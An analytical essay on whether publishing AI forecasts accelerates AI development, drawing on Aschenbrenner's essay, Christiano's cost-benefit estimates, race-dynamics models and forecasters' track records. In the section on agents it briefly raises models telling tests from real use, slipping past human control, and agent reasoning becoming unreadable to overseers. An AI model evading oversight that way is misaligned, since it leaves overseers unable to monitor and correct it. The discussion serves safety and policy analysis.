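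Situational Awareness predicted that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. It said the government need not own the companies and might deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It also called for democratic allies to pool their efforts, and for other countries to receive some of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

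Parts of this plan could slow AI down. He wanted strict vetting of researchers and a lead over China large enough that the United States could give up some of it for safety. But spending trillions on chips and power would speed AI up, and so would the claim that the free world's survival was at stake.

### What can be traced to it

The essay attracted attention. In the month it came out, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it in ten takeaways and called it a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run and protect a project to build superintelligence, states that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea went mainstream with the essay. If the idea is harmful, this is a clear description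 of an attention hazard. The essay may not have prompted the report itself, whose authors said they had been working on the question for 12 months, which means they started around the time the essay appeared.

Some money is traceable too. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes an AGI investment fund that Aschenbrenner launched alongside his essay. He says its anchor investors included Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, but they had probably agreed to invest before the essay was public. Much of what he describes buying is shares in listed companies. Unless the company is issuing new shares, that money goes to the previous shareholder rather than into chips or power stations, although a higher share price can help the company raise money later. He also stands to gain if his predictions persuade other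 investors, which is a reason to read the essay with some care, even if he is sincere.

The link to government policy is much weaker. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the top recommendation of 32. It came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and its wording is close to his. However, people in Silicon Valley had been making the Manhattan Project comparison for years, and the commission's work already centered on competition with China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave a reason he could have reached without reading the essay. He told Reuters, as quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, that historically, countries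 that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

People worried about AI risk still suspected a connection. In the comments on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024), one person wrote of the new arms race that "we contributed", and another guessed that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essay might matter more than the commission. Neither comment is evidence that the essay changed policy.

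An influential forecast is hard to tell from a merely accurate one, because the predicted events follow publication in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to compare predictions about things companies were already doing with proposals that required persuading somebody. The scorecard in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which runs to May 2026, allows this comparison, though that is not the paper's purpose. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Meta, for example, had ordered ten gas plants for a single data centre project. But Aschenbrenner had opened his essay by describing a scramble for power contracts and electrical transformers, so the build-out had begun before he published it.

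His political proposals did depend on persuasion, and most had not been carried out. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had loosened export controls on chips, although he had expected it to tighten them. An executive order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, directed national laboratories to use AI for science and explicitly compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but by then the comparison was common. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this assessment could change.

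The comparison suggests that the essay had little effect as a programme, though it may have had more as a description of a race. If Washington acted on the rivalry but ignored the proposals on security and the alliance, the forecast could have sped up AI without achieving what its author wanted, and the scorecard would not show that effect.

Sevilla, Epoch's director, has given first-hand support for one link in the chain. He has said that Aschenbrenner's essay relied heavily on Epoch's work, as did *AI 2027*, although he disagreed with both. He opposes treating AI as a military technology, but Aschenbrenner used Epoch's data to support nearly the opposite view, and people who publish trend analyses cannot prevent such uses.

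### Caution as well as money

The main reply to this view is that forecasts may also make people outside the laboratories more cautious, and that this caution should be weighed against the money forecasts attract. An official who expects very powerful AI by 2027 might fund a race, but might also demand tests, better security or a pause. Aschenbrenner noted that in 2023 AGI went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders, so attention had already brought scrutiny as well as investment.

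Claybrough partly accepts this. He objected to Epoch's silence about the dangers as well as to its publications, which suggests that he would have minded the forecasts less if they had come with warnings. But warnings do not reliably make readers cautious. Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to controlling superintelligence and wrote that failure could easily be catastrophic, but a reader in a defence ministry may well remember better his claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

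Investors can also act on a forecast faster than people who want companies to slow down. An investor who believes it can buy shares the same day without anyone's permission. Someone who believes it and wants a slowdown has to persuade the companies or a legislature, and perhaps a foreign government as well. But if they succeed, the resulting rule also binds people who never believed the forecast, which no single investment can do.

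## The view that forecasts do some harm and more good

In a 2023 post, Christiano accepted that publishing what AI can do would bring in some extra investment and help some researchers. He still favoured publishing, because he thought people who underestimate AI prepare for it badly. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had asked him to write the post while it was deciding how much to reveal about its tests of language models.

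He was mostly discussing existing models, but he also wanted people to understand how capabilities were "likely to change over time", which is what forecasters try to estimate.

Applying his estimates to forecasts is a further step that could change the result in either direction. A test result is usually more reliable than a forecast, and a wrong forecast may lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. But governments can take years to pass a law, so an official who waits for test results may start too late.

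### What people could do with the information

Christiano's first example was security. A company that underestimates how much harm a thief could do with its model will guard the model too lightly. Even cautious companies can underestimate their models, for example by wrongly assuming that a model cannot tell a test from real use or find a way around human control. Clear public evidence of what models can do also makes it harder to defend a reckless policy by claiming that the models are weak.

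He expected governments to respond more strongly than investors, because officials tend to wait for clarity and consensus. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, especially over the following few years, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise.

### Christiano's estimate of costs and benefits

Christiano first asked whether speeding up AI agents would do much harm. He guessed that a day of progress gained now would delay later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day of extra time would be about twice as valuable once AI systems were very powerful than it would be now, because researchers could then study dangerous behaviour directly and governments would take it more seriously.

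On these guesses, the world loses one day of preparation now and gets back half a day worth twice as much. Since 0.5 × 2 = 1, the trade breaks even. The answer depends heavily on both numbers, however. Christiano thought that a later day might often be worth much more than two present ones. The table shows the net gain, in present days, from speeding up agents by one day, across his range for the days given back:

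| Days given back later | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If speeding up AI now does not slow it down later, acceleration is a pure loss, however valuable later days are. The loss is larger for chips if, as Christiano thought, accelerating hardware also speeds up later progress. Suppose a day gained in chip supply now brings AI forward by a further half day later, and a later day is worth twice as much as a day now. The net result is then −1 − (0.5 × 2) = −2. This matters for forecasts because forecasters such as Aschenbrenner have pointed investors towards chips and electricity more than towards better software for agents.

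The trade has probably also got worse since 2023. Christiano reasoned that the benefit is largest in neglected areas, because investment in them has more room to grow later. AI agents were neglected then but are now a major commercial product. If very powerful systems are also closer, a day now is already worth nearly as much as a day later, so there is less to gain by waiting. Both changes push the net benefit below zero, which fits with Christiano's later support for a pause.

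He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused. He did not explain how he arrived at this range, and said the benefits were hard to quantify because nobody has a good measure of public understanding.

That ratio leaves some room for error. If a forecast improved preparation only a fifth as much as a test result that caused the same acceleration, publishing it would do as much good as harm at the bottom of his range and twice as much good as harm at the top. A reader who thinks most forecasts are wrong, or that hardly anyone prepares because of them, could reasonably put the fraction below a fifth.

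### The objection about how agents would develop

Christiano was relaxed about agents partly because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In 2023 an agent was usually a language model that broke a job into steps, wrote them out in words and carried them out one at a time. People could read the steps and stop the agent if it planned something unacceptable. Such an agent could also do the same work with a smaller model, which he thought less likely to deceive its makers.

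The main objection in the comments was that developers would not keep building agents from readable steps. One commenter expected them to train agents end to end instead, rewarding a model for succeeding at a long task and letting it find its own method. The steps might then become unreadable, or stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. The commenter thought this was one of the worst ways AI could develop, and pointed out that Auto-GPT, the best-known agent built from readable steps, did not really work.

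Christiano replied that models already did much better when they wrote out their reasoning, and that they had learned to write it out almost entirely by copying people. He was willing to bet that the benefits of written reasoning and tool use would keep growing, and that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference.

He seems to have been only partly right. Models still write out their reasoning steps, but developers no longer get those steps simply by having models imitate people. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, but it had learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The commenter later cited R1 as a model whose written reasoning already contained strange things. Another participant replied that language models were still poor at reasoning through several steps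 without writing them down, which gives developers a reason to keep the reasoning visible.

The argument about understanding still holds. The same commenter thought that sharing information about capabilities was still good overall. Another participant, who doubted that faster agents were harmless, also thought the value of understanding was enough to justify publishing a good deal. Christiano agreed that either reason would be enough by itself. Understanding is the relevant reason for forecasts, since forecasters do not build safer agents by predicting them.

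Other objections to the arithmetic apply whatever form agents take. One reader suspected that experience with agents now would help developers build better ones later, in which case early investment might do little to slow later progress. Another noticed that Christiano had to assume the next big jump in capabilities would not be catastrophic, since extra time after a catastrophe would be of no use. Christiano thought the past decade supported his view that early investment slows later progress, but he did not claim to have settled the matter.

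### What rivals do when they know each other's strength

Other researchers have studied whether teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

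Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three cases. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety is at most 1 in all three cases.

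- If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams cut more corners.
- If everybody's capability is public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader takes large risks only when the second team is close behind.

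Putting two teams into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), skill important (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), skill unimportant (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, which Armstrong and colleagues called an information hazard. Public knowledge is worst in the first row because two teams are quite likely to be close in strength. When each team knows only its own strength, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every other team is weak too. In the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so even this model does not show that openness about rivals is always harmful.

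Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with an element of luck. In their two-player version, a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is here the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 95% if *m* is 30. In a race that is mostly luck, there is little point in giving up safety for a slightly better score.

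Emery-Xu and colleagues found that ignorance was still at least as safe as private knowledge, but that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge unless the race was highly decisive. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge became the more dangerous of the two when decisiveness (*m*) reached 6. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% for both private and public knowledge at the same settings. So even where public knowledge is more dangerous, the difference may be small.

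Learning about a rival can have opposite effects. Two states that discover they are close may both cut corners, while a state that discovers it is far behind may give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of false beliefs with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They illustrate the danger of accurate information with Sputnik, which publicly showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind and prompted President Eisenhower to speed up the US satellite programme. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

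An experiment gives some reason to doubt that bad news calms a race by making laggards give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a simplified game may behave quite differently from a company board.

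### Applying the models to forecasts

These models describe what rivals know about present capabilities. They also calculate the chance of a disaster, not how soon AI arrives, so they cannot confirm Christiano's estimate of acceleration. But a forecast could change several of the models' quantities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the technology. They point out that scientists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government greatly increased its spending. A forecast that makes the route to powerful AI look short and certain could have a similar effect. The effect should be weaker if the forecast includes a wide range of dates and the ways it could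 be wrong.

Another is enmity, which can be high because two states already dislike each other or because the loser would be very vulnerable. A claim that the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage raises the second kind of enmity, even if it contains no information about who is ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid progress could add to the danger. Their example was media excitement about language models, at a time when experts on average gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. Many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner, so it has become harder to tell which forecasts are hype. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also cautioned against relying on any one model, including their own.

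Both of these models treat the race as a single decision. Real companies can watch and respond to one another, which makes information more useful for helping them hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

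A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. When two firms are level with each other and with safety, keeping to the pace of safety research instead of racing lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Both firms do better by keeping to that pace if the hazard from racing is at least as large as the growth they give up. In an example with invented numbers, racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research advances at half of top speed, so pacing is better for both once the hazard reaches 10% a year.

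One firm may still be tempted to race ahead, particularly if it can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay between building a capability and deploying it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Forecasts based on public data do not shorten this delay, but METR's report on Anthropic's unreleased models did. By their reasoning, the report may have made restraint easier, even if it also gave rivals a reason to hurry.

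More transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related model where stopping is permanent, and finds that firms may race until disaster if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. But when a firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, rather than a type that never stops, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first. If confidence is low, both rational firms keep racing regardless. A forecast that portrays a rival as certain to race could lower that confidence and make a pause harder to arrange, even if the forecast's dates are right.

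### How publishers decide what to release

Under Epoch AI's 2022 procedure, staff discussed any planned publication that a colleague objected to, and held it back if they thought the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they asked trusted outsiders for advice. Epoch also circulated some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case who should see it.

When a reader asked how often the policy had changed anything, one of Epoch's staff recalled three serious discussions about particular publications, none of which had led to a substantive change. But Epoch had also dropped a project or cut something from an article at least three times, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. The policy seems to have worked mainly by making staff cautious before anybody formally objected.

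METR has become more open. In 2023, then called ARC Evals, it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out transcripts and details of the agents. It reported how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare the models. One commenter had worried that companies would compete for the best score. METR now publishes a time horizon for each named model, so anyone can compare them.

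The AI Futures Project publishes the dates it predicts and much of the reasoning behind them, largely because it wants companies and governments to act on its forecasts.

Researchers who test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon face a similar trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting such tests proposes three tiers of disclosure. It says that openness lets other researchers check and build on the results, but that reports may also increase the danger by making more people aware of how to misuse AI.

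Forecasters have less room to do this, because a forecast without its date or its reasoning is not much use. They could still be more careful with advice about how to remove a particular bottleneck. That advice would help a developer, but an official deciding when to have a law ready mostly needs to know the date and roughly how uncertain it is.

Christiano disagreed that silence was the safe choice when in doubt, because keeping the public ignorant could also be disastrous. He agreed that a small group should not take risks that most informed people oppose, but believed that most safety researchers supported sharing. Another commenter, also worried about secrecy, said that safety researchers who avoided discussing where AI was heading were unprepared when agents arrived, while the people building agents had talked freely among themselves.

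### Attention from governments

One campaigner for a pause in AI development has questioned whether forecasts help people prepare, arguing that the danger has been clear for years and that anyone with a good plan should not need to change it at every new estimate. The campaigner had seen people abandon promising projects that might not peak until 2029 for faster but worse ones, and added that dates gave sceptics something to quibble over.

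Someone who disagreed replied that most of the people who will make the important decisions do not follow AI closely, and that well-supported forecasts had already persuaded some of them, including people in governments, to take AI seriously. The forecasts also sometimes gave later dates than people inside AI companies were talking about, so a reader who had heard only that talk might become less hurried.

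Critics of forecasting see the same attention from governments as a harm, pointing to the US commission that called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters can point to the more than 1,300 computer scientists who, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, urged the US government in September 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Both episodes are hard to trace to a particular forecast, and by then people also had many alarming AI products to react to.

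Christiano's ratio of five to ten depends on how officials respond when they understand AI better. He counted policy reactions among the benefits because he expected that understanding to help officials handle AI's risks. If many of them decide to fund a race instead, some of those reactions are harmful.

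## Whether a forecast can be as convincing as a demonstration

Officials and investors act on a forecast only if they believe it, whether they respond by preparing for powerful AI or by funding more of it. A forecast will usually be less convincing than a product people can see working, because a forecaster has only arguments and a past record to offer. It may still be convincing enough to change what somebody does.

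### A small model of belief and investment

Suppose a developer invests in a capability if it thinks the capability is more than 50% likely to be feasible. The developer updates this probability on new evidence using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the capability is feasible divided by the probability of the evidence if it is not.

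To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster predicts a capability in 60% of the cases where it is feasible and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. The forecaster's prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A working demonstration might have a ratio of 100, because very few demonstrations are faked or mistaken.

| Belief beforehand | After a forecast (ratio 3) | After a demonstration (ratio 100) |
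|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43%, no investment | 96%, investment |
| 40% | 67%, investment | 99%, investment |
| 95% | 98%, investment as before | Over 99.9%, investment as before |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L* changes the decision only if the developer's initial belief was between 1/(1 + *L*) and 50%. That range is 25% to 50% for the forecast and about 1% to 50% for the demonstration, so a demonstration can persuade developers who are far more sceptical.

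Products can also affect how much a forecast matters. Suppose a developer starts at 10%. The forecast alone would raise its belief to 25%, which is not enough for it to invest. If a competitor launches a related but weaker product, and the launch has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the capability in question, the launch alone would raise the belief to 31%, which is still not enough. Together, the launch and the forecast raise it to 57%, and the developer invests. If the product had been more impressive, with a ratio of 20, the launch alone would have raised the belief to 69%, and the developer would have invested without any forecast.

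A forecast therefore matters most to readers whom products have almost convinced. This weakens the argument that launches make forecasts redundant, because a launch may bring some readers close enough to being convinced that a forecast can then persuade them. The comparison in the table also needs qualifying, since a demonstration has a ratio of 100 only for the capability it demonstrates and a much lower ratio for the next one.

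The threshold will not always be 50%. If a project costs *c* and would be worth *v* if it succeeded, it is worth attempting when the developer's belief that it will succeed is above *c*/*v*. A payoff of ten times the cost lowers the threshold to 10%, and the same forecast then persuades developers to invest if their belief was between about 4% and 10%. When the payoff is very large, a forecast can persuade quite sceptical developers, but more developers would also have invested without it.

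The same arithmetic applies to beliefs about dates. A forecast can make a company more confident that a capability will exist by 2032 without changing its confidence that the capability is feasible.

### Counting the same data twice

A likelihood ratio of 3 is generous for a forecast that uses only data the reader has already considered. Suppose an investor has studied METR's time horizons and put the chance of some capability by 2028 at 40%. An analyst then draws a line through the same points and publishes the date when it reaches that capability. Given those points, the analyst would have drawn the same line whether or not the capability was coming by 2028.

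If *D* is the data the reader has already weighed and *F* is the forecast, the relevant ratio is

P(*F* | capability arrives, *D*) / P(*F* | capability does not arrive, *D*).

When the forecast depends only on *D*, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. The investor should stay at 40%, because moving to 67% would count METR's results twice.

The ratio is exactly 1 only for a reader who has already worked out everything the data imply, and few people have. Aschenbrenner's friends in San Francisco apparently knew the facts behind The Project but had not put them together. A good analyst may also know which measurements to distrust.

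People can also be too impressed when several forecasts agree. Three independent forecasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a belief from 20% to 87%. If all three rest entirely on the same data, the second and third add nothing, and the belief should rise only to 43%. Sevilla has said that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* relied heavily on Epoch's work, so a reader who takes them as two separate confirmations of fast progress will be more confident than the evidence justifies. This mistake matters to anyone worried about acceleration because investors act on their beliefs even when they have reasoned badly.

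### Learning from a rival's success

Economists have studied a similar problem in research races. Most early models assumed that everybody knew an invention was possible and was unsure only about when somebody would make it. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption. In Choi's model, when a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm is further behind and less likely to win. But it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, so it expects to need less time.

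In earlier models, a follower slows down or gives up once the leader pulls ahead. Hussain explains in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that in Choi's model the follower speeds up instead, because the leader has shown that something apparently impossible can be done. This is close to a formal account of demonstration hazard. Choi also suggests that the model may explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations, presumably because using one would encourage competitors.

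A launch is often an intermediate success of this kind. It gives competitors some evidence about whether the later stages of building much stronger AI are achievable.

Hussain then builds a model without an all-or-nothing threshold. Firms share a belief about how likely the invention is to be feasible, and each chooses how much effort to put into research. If the invention is feasible, the chance of discovery at each moment is proportional to effort. If it isn't, no amount of effort will help. In equilibrium, each firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the invention being feasible, multiplied by the effort it would make if it were certain of that.

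In Hussain's model, a forecast that raises a firm's belief from 20% to 43% more than doubles its effort, whereas the earlier firm with a 50% threshold did nothing. Because costs rise with the square of effort, spending goes up more than fourfold. For a firm that was already at 95%, the same forecast adds only about 3% to its effort. Belief rises most, by about 27 percentage points, for a firm that starts at roughly 37%. Undecided readers therefore still respond most in absolute terms, but sceptics who would not commit to a whole project may hire a few more researchers.

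Firms in this model also become more pessimistic as time passes without a discovery, and this happens faster when more of them are trying. AI developers have rarely waited long enough to become pessimistic, because somebody has launched a better AI model every few months. A forecaster could have more influence in a field where nothing had worked for ten years and people were starting to leave.

Both models describe firms that learn from success or failure, so applying them to outside forecasters is an extension. Firms that follow a competitor also have not necessarily learned anything about feasibility. Another explanation in the same literature is that firms delay investing because keeping their options open is valuable. Once one firm commits, the others gain less by waiting, and they may all follow.

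Cold fusion, Hussain's example, shows that even a claimed demonstration can mislead. In 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had done only one experiment and had not verified it, because they believed an Italian team was about to announce the same result. Other scientists made many attempts to repeat the experiment, most of which failed, and research tapered off. For a time, the unverified claim affected other laboratories much as a real demonstration would have.

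### Products announced in advance

A company that announces a product before it exists is making a forecast it can help fulfil. Economists disagree about how seriously customers and rivals should take such announcements.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) examined goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. An established standard for such goods can hold back a better one, because the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. They found that announcing a new product early could be critical to its success. Customers who expect the product can wait for it, so the announcement can have an effect before anyone has seen the product work. This may or may not benefit society.

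There is less reason to believe such an announcement if the company loses nothing by making it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If a company would say the same thing whether or not its product was any good, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the announcement is not evidence of the product's quality. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) shows how reputation can make the announcement partly informative, since a company that wants customers to believe its next announcement has a reason not to exaggerate this one.

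Firms also have competitive reasons to exaggerate. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that may falsely announce a product to deter a rival from developing the same one. In an extension where the firm's real plans can leak, the rival sometimes postpones development to find out what they are, despite the risk of being late, and sometimes starts immediately.

A convincing announcement can slow a competitor down. A small AI company might well abandon a project after hearing that OpenAI expects to finish the same thing in a year. A large company or a government might hurry instead, and people who assess the danger of forecasts tend to count only that reaction.

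Announced dates are not very reliable even when the company controls the work. Bayus, Jain and Rao reported in 2001 that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. But missing a date can be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal found in 1997 that, for 101 firms that had missed deadlines for new products, announcing the delay cut market value by 5.25% on average. A company that names a date in public is therefore taking some risk, and its announcement deserves a bit more weight than a claim that risks nothing.

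To get the likelihood ratio from a record of delays, we would also need to know how often similar products appeared on time without an announcement. The same problem arises with forecasters. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look impressive when progress is rapid, even if they would have predicted the same in a slow period.

### How forecasters did in 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, asked people to predict how far the technology would get by the end of the year. The 421 respondents were a self-selected group. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts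 with what happened:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
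| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, and their large errors about AI itself were mostly underestimates. Anyone who had dismissed their forecasts as hype would have been surprised by the hacking scores and even more by the revenue. Epoch AI thinks some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing results that might attract scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. A separate study found that biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had drastically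 underestimated how much AI could help with biology.

But a large part of some of these gains was visible almost from the start. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, more than half of the rise to 40.7%. Respondents who knew about o3 had to predict only the rest. Some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified apparently started from the old 55% figure, which would have lowered the median, but the median was still above the actual score.

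The survey is also little help in judging longer-range forecasts. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what they mean. Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects powerful AI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to different views on whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards machines that can do everything. Results like those in the table are therefore about as likely if Lifland is right as if Erdil is, which means their likelihood ratio is near 1.

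### How far "AI 2027" was off

The AI Futures Project marked its own predictions in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that, on quantitative measures, progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The individual results varied a great deal:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
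- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October.
- The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The group now thought that the leading American companies were at most two months apart.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. For time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 66% of the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. A competitor who planned around that graph would have expected AI to handle long tasks too soon.

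If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would have gone from automating all coding to being superintelligent between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That is a substantial delay, but it would make little difference to someone who has to order turbines six years ahead.

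*AI 2027* was also never quite a best guess. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He said they accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one because it can be more useful for thinking things through. The detail probably also makes the story more persuasive, so readers can easily give a scenario more credit than its writers do.

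### Dates that keep moving

The group's members moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. By November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

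Forecasters reasonably change their minds when they get new evidence. But a company that has seen a forecast date move by more than a year in a single quarter will hesitate to commit billions of dollars based on the latest one.

Trends in METR's time horizons leave similar room for disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. It says Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, can do tasks that take a person 12 hours. To reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the horizon has to double 3.7 times. This would take 15 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one, so the forecast is for either mid-2027 or spring 2028.

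Even Anthropic's own examples give different rates. In them, the task length Claude models can handle rises from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The first increase is one doubling every 2.7 months, and the second is one every four months. Three models are too few to establish that progress slowed, but they show how much a forecast can depend on its starting point.

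METR's tests can no longer measure the longest horizons accurately, so readers can't tell from the next point on the chart alone whether those horizons are still doubling every four months. Forecasts of month-long tasks have therefore become harder to check while becoming more relevant to companies' plans.

### What developers predict about themselves

A developer's forecast could be more informative than an outsider's, because the developer knows how its next models are performing. It could also be less honest, since a prediction of rapid success may help the company raise money and recruit staff.

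Anthropic's published forecast is that, if the trend in time horizons holds, AI will manage tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and perhaps in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Anyone with METR's public data could have worked this out, so the forecast by itself should hardly change the expectations of a reader who knows those data.

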